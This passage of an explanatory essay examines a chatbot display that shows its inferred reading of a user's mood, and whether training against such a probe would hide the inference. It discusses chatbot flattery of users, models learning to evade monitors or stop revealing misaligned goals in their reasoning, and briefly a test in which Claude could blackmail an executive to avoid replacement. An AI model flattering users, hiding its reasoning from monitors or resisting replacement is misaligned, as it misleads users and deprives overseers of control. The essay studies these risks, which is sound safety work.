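1,000 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 21

Showing the display only on request protects a third as many people as before, but it also reduces the number who see a reading to 50, a sixth as many. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the readings do, which nobody has measured.

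Showing the display only to auditors would spare users the distress and leave them no reading to try to influence. After the random E-meter fooled people, Springer and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, in which a regulator would check consequential algorithms as government inspectors check scales and fuel pumps. Auditors could run the steering tests described earlier, which few users could do. They also wouldn't have to read anyone's private conversations if they used invented ones.

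But when a user asks about their plan, auditors can't tell them that the chatbot has wrongly assumed they want comfort. Only the user can correct that mistake. An audit also relies on the company to fix the problems auditors find, and on the auditors being independent enough to publish them if the company doesn't fix them.

The evidence favours giving auditors full access and giving users readings on request. The chatbot should tell everyone in advance that it estimates their mood, so they know they can ask. It could also offer the reading when a user asks for a verdict, since flattery can do the most damage then. The offer should describe what the chatbot assumes the user wants, which the user can easily dispute, and show the emotion word only after a further click. An always-on version could be an optional setting once a clinically supervised trial that includes people with a history of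 depression or anxiety has shown how it affects them.

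## Would training against the displayed signal hide the inference?

A company that trains its chatbot to produce more pleasant mood readings could end up with a reassuring display and a chatbot that flatters people almost as much as before. This could happen because the displayed signal, the measurement behind the display, differs from the inference it is supposed to track. No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot against a mood display, but researchers have trained models against other internal readings, and the results depended heavily on how they did the training.

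### How a display becomes a training target

Suppose that users complain about labels such as "discouraged, seeking reassurance". The company could respond by subtracting a penalty from the reward that guides the chatbot's training:

reward = user's rating − k × p

Here p is the probe's reading for "discouraged", and k sets how heavily the penalty counts. The engineers might mean well, having noticed that flattery often follows high readings. But they would be penalising the chatbot for inferring that the user is discouraged, which wouldn't make the user any less discouraged.

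Users' ratings can have a similar effect without any penalty. Suppose that 80% of users give a reply a thumbs-up when the display reads "neutral", but only 70% do when it reads "discouraged", because the label embarrasses them. Replies labelled "neutral" then get ten more thumbs-up per hundred. If the company trains on these ratings, training could favour neutral labels even though nobody at the company asked for them.

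The strength of this effect depends on when the display takes its reading. If it takes one before the reply begins, every possible reply to that message has the same label, so training that compares several replies to the same message would not favor one because of its label. Readings taken during the reply can differ between possible replies, so ratings could influence them. Over a longer conversation, a chatbot might also learn to steer users away from discussing their feelings, since users who never mention the friend's criticism are less likely to see an embarrassing label.

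A company can also favour pleasant readings when it chooses which version to release. If it trains ten versions and releases the one whose display upset the fewest trial users, it has selected for pleasant readings without training on them. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update largely because trial users liked it, and a display that users liked could influence a similar decision. A company could even raise the threshold at which the display shows "discouraged" without changing the model.

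### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before anyone trains on a mood reading, it may track the chatbot's inference and help outsiders detect flattery. Once the company rewards low readings, training favours any change to the model that lowers them, whether or not it reduces flattery. Users still give high ratings to replies that suit their mood, so training also rewards the chatbot for using the inference. The chatbot would therefore get the most reward by keeping the reading low while still using the inference.

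A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) suggested that an accurate model of other people's feelings might survive training because it is useful for so many things. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments, agreeing that it would survive but saying it could become invisible to the tool meant to read it.

The following invented figures show what a company might find before and after such training.

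| Share of chats with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An alarming mood reading | 40% | 5% |
| Flattery, according to independent judges | 30% | 28% |

Before training, 1,000 chats produced 400 alarming readings, enough to cover all 300 flattering chats. After training, there were 50 alarming readings and 280 flattering chats. If the company looked only at the display, it would conclude that the problem had shrunk by seven-eighths, when flattery had fallen by only a fifteenth. Even if every remaining alarming reading appeared beside flattery, at least 230 flattering chats (82%) would carry no warning, and some users would take the calm label as a sign that the praise was sincere.

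A fall in alarming readings can also be good news. Cheng and colleagues found a tendency to overestimate how much validation people want from an AI. A company that corrected this tendency would see fewer "seeking reassurance" labels and probably less flattery. The display would look much the same if training had only hidden the inference, so testers need a measure of flattery that doesn't rely on the display. They could give the chatbot business plans that experts have already assessed, then have people who can't see the mood readings judge its replies.

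A tester could also check the emotion word by running the same saved conversations through the old and new versions of the chatbot. The users' messages would be identical, so the share of users the chatbot reads as "discouraged" at the start should hardly change. If the share fell from 40% to 5%, at least one version's display would be badly wrong.

Models trained against a monitor have sometimes learned to evade it, as *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports.

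### Emotions a model doesn't express

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic warn of a related problem with the emotions that a model itself expresses. They write that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. Their study didn't test this prediction by training a model in this way. They suggest training models to report emotional considerations instead, though they are highly uncertain about the best approach.

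The study did find representations of "deflected" emotion, which a situation implies but the speaker doesn't express. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character feels one of 15 emotions but displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairs. In one, an employee who has missed a promotion is desperate about medical bills but calmly tells a coworker that the person who got the job will do well.

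The researchers computed vectors from these dialogues much as they had from their emotional stories. The vectors for negative emotions responded to passages such as one in which a person says "I am not angry" but probably is. In a steering test, a fictional man whose grandmother had just died originally said he felt lost without her. When the researchers added the vector for deflected sadness, he said he was fine and just needed to be alone.

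The vector for deflected anger was also active when Claude replied calmly to insults, but not when users described injustices such as child abuse and Claude openly expressed its negative reaction. The researchers concluded that the deflection vectors represent the act of not expressing an emotion, rather than a hidden emotional state. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, steering with these vectors had little or no effect on how often it did so, while steering with the ordinary "desperate" vector had a large effect. The researchers couldn't explain why the deflection vectors also responded to some strongly positive messages.

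Both the warning and the findings about Claude's replies concern the emotion a model expresses, not its reading of the user. They make it more plausible that a model could sound calm while internally representing something else, but they are not evidence that training would make a chatbot hide its estimate of a user's mood.

### Keeping the display out of training

The simplest safeguard is never to train on the reading. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on what a model produces and never on the technique they use to inspect how it got there, because they need that technique to detect misbehavior.

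The AI industry has a similar norm for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers generally avoid training this reasoning to "look nice". A company that trained its mood display to look nice would lose information in much the same way.

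Even developers that want to follow such a rule can break it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models to a training signal. One error affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI had a similar accident, which Redwood Research discusses in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the review's hypothetical, the model revealed a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of those episodes, or 15 in every million overall, and the grader marked it down each time. The model could then learn to stop mentioning such goals while its average score for readable reasoning stayed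 the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely. Still, a company shouldn't rely on an average to check a mood display, because the display could remain accurate for most users while its readings disappeared for the few in serious distress.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that even training only on a model's answers can make its written reasoning less revealing.

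User ratings make full separation harder still, because people who have seen the display can't rate the reply as if they hadn't. A company could train only on ratings of replies for which the user didn't open the display. In the earlier example of a display on request, users opened 5% of the readings, so this would exclude only a small share of ratings. But the excluded ratings would come from people who had looked for signs of flattery and might have marked it down. Excluding them would keep the display more accurate but remove one way it could make the chatbot more honest. The separation would also be incomplete, since someone who once saw an embarrassing label might rate later replies lower without opening the display again.

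The company could instead use those ratings to choose which chats to review. If a user opened the display and then gave the reply a thumbs-down, the company could ask the user's permission to send the chat to a reviewer. The reviewer would judge the advice without seeing the mood reading, and the company would train on that judgement.

### Training on the flattery itself

A company that wants less flattery can reward honest verdicts directly. Another model could play discouraged and cheerful users who submit the same weak plans, and the company could compare how often each group gets praise. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot praised 70% of weak plans from discouraged users and 20% of those from cheerful users. The chatbot could close that gap by praising 70% of everyone's weak plans, so the company has to reward a low rate of praise for both groups.

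Goodhart's law applies to this reward too. A chatbot could learn to criticise the kinds of plan that appear in training and go on praising others, so the company should reserve some kinds for testing. It should also test how the chatbot responds to good plans and check the tone of its replies, since pushing Claude away from warmth made it harsher as well as less sycophantic.

Keeping user ratings out of training would not by itself end flattery, because Yang and colleagues found that models were already sycophantic before any training on preferences. They also scored the models' training datasets by how strongly each activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example replies to imitate. The scores support the researchers' advice to start by choosing and editing the training data, though they don't prove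 that those examples caused the sycophancy.

The aim is to change how the chatbot uses the inference while keeping the inference itself. A chatbot that can't tell when someone is upset can't soften a criticism or comfort a frightened person. It also couldn't meet the legal duties in China and California to respond to people in crisis. In the invented table, success would mean that alarming readings stay near 40% while flattery falls from 30% to 5%. The user with the business plan would still see "discouraged", and the chatbot would gently tell them that the revenue forecast was wrong.

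### The case for training on internal readings

Some researchers think that a ban on training with internal readings goes too far. Neel Nanda, who works on interpreting models at Google DeepMind, defends research on such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal readings are worse stand-ins than behaviour. Internal readings may also capture things that are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons. For example, a single favourable reply about a business plan doesn't show whether the chatbot was responding to the plan or to the user's mood.

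*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, offers some of the best evidence for this view. The researchers trained open models to be less harmful or more honest, using probe readings as the only signal of good behaviour. They measured the behaviour separately.

When the researchers kept the harmfulness probe fixed, the result resembled the invented table. The penalty from the probe fell to zero, but the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful answers became much less common when the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed.

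Training with refitted probes also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its own stated beliefs. The score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the design of the probe. In one published example, which is close to a case of sycophancy, a user who is certain that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed asks for a forceful article saying so. The original model wrote about a "hoax", while the retrained one told the user that the claim was unfounded.

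The researchers then trained new probes from scratch to test whether dishonesty and harmfulness could still be detected in the retrained models. The new probes detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model, and harmfulness about as well as before. But training against a probe penalises bad answers without specifying a good one. Asked how to make a bomb, one retrained model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other answers in the harmfulness experiments were garbled. A chatbot trained this way to avoid flattery might stop praising a weak plan but say nothing useful about it.

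Nanda had expected refitting to make this kind of training more effective but also more dangerous, because enough of it would leave a model that no probe could read. That loss of readability didn't appear in the later experiment, but the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers say the effect of stronger training pressure remains unclear. A commercial developer might well apply such pressure.

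Wehner and Fritz reached a similar result for toxic language in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). After fine-tuning, new probes consistently reached high accuracy, but the accuracy of the original probes depended on the training method. They named sycophancy among the behaviours that still needed testing.

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models and has a commercial interest in this kind of training, acknowledges in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that a model can learn to fool a probe if developers train against it naively. The company instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the probe's readings to reward the model in training. It reports that this reduced made-up answers and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. It also suggests using different tools for training and testing.

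Critics replying to Nanda's post doubt that developers could be sure their testing tools were still reliable. If a company trains on internal readings and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it needs a detector unaffected by the training to confirm that the behaviour has gone. Nanda answers that tools may fail separately, so a nonlinear probe might still work after a linear one has stopped. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also favours more openness to training on imperfect signals, though it accepts that this partly rewards misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

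Byrnes defends only a narrow version of training on internal readings. He compares it to compassion. People can feel rewarded or distressed by what they believe about a friend, even one who is far away. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, so such a reward can change what people want without directly distorting what they believe. Language models lack that separation, and he thinks straightforward training on their internal readings is almost certainly a very bad idea.

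Even a company that never trains on the display should rebuild it after each update, because ordinary training can also change the activations that a probe reads. Rebuilding it would mean fitting a new probe to the updated model, checking the probe on conversations that weren't used to fit it, and repeating the steering tests described earlier.

Outside auditors should build a separate probe from their own conversations and keep both the probe and the conversations from the company. If the company's display began to show calm after an update while the auditors' probe still detected discouragement, the auditors would have reason to investigate. If both showed calm, the auditors would still need to submit weak business plans and count how many the chatbot praised.
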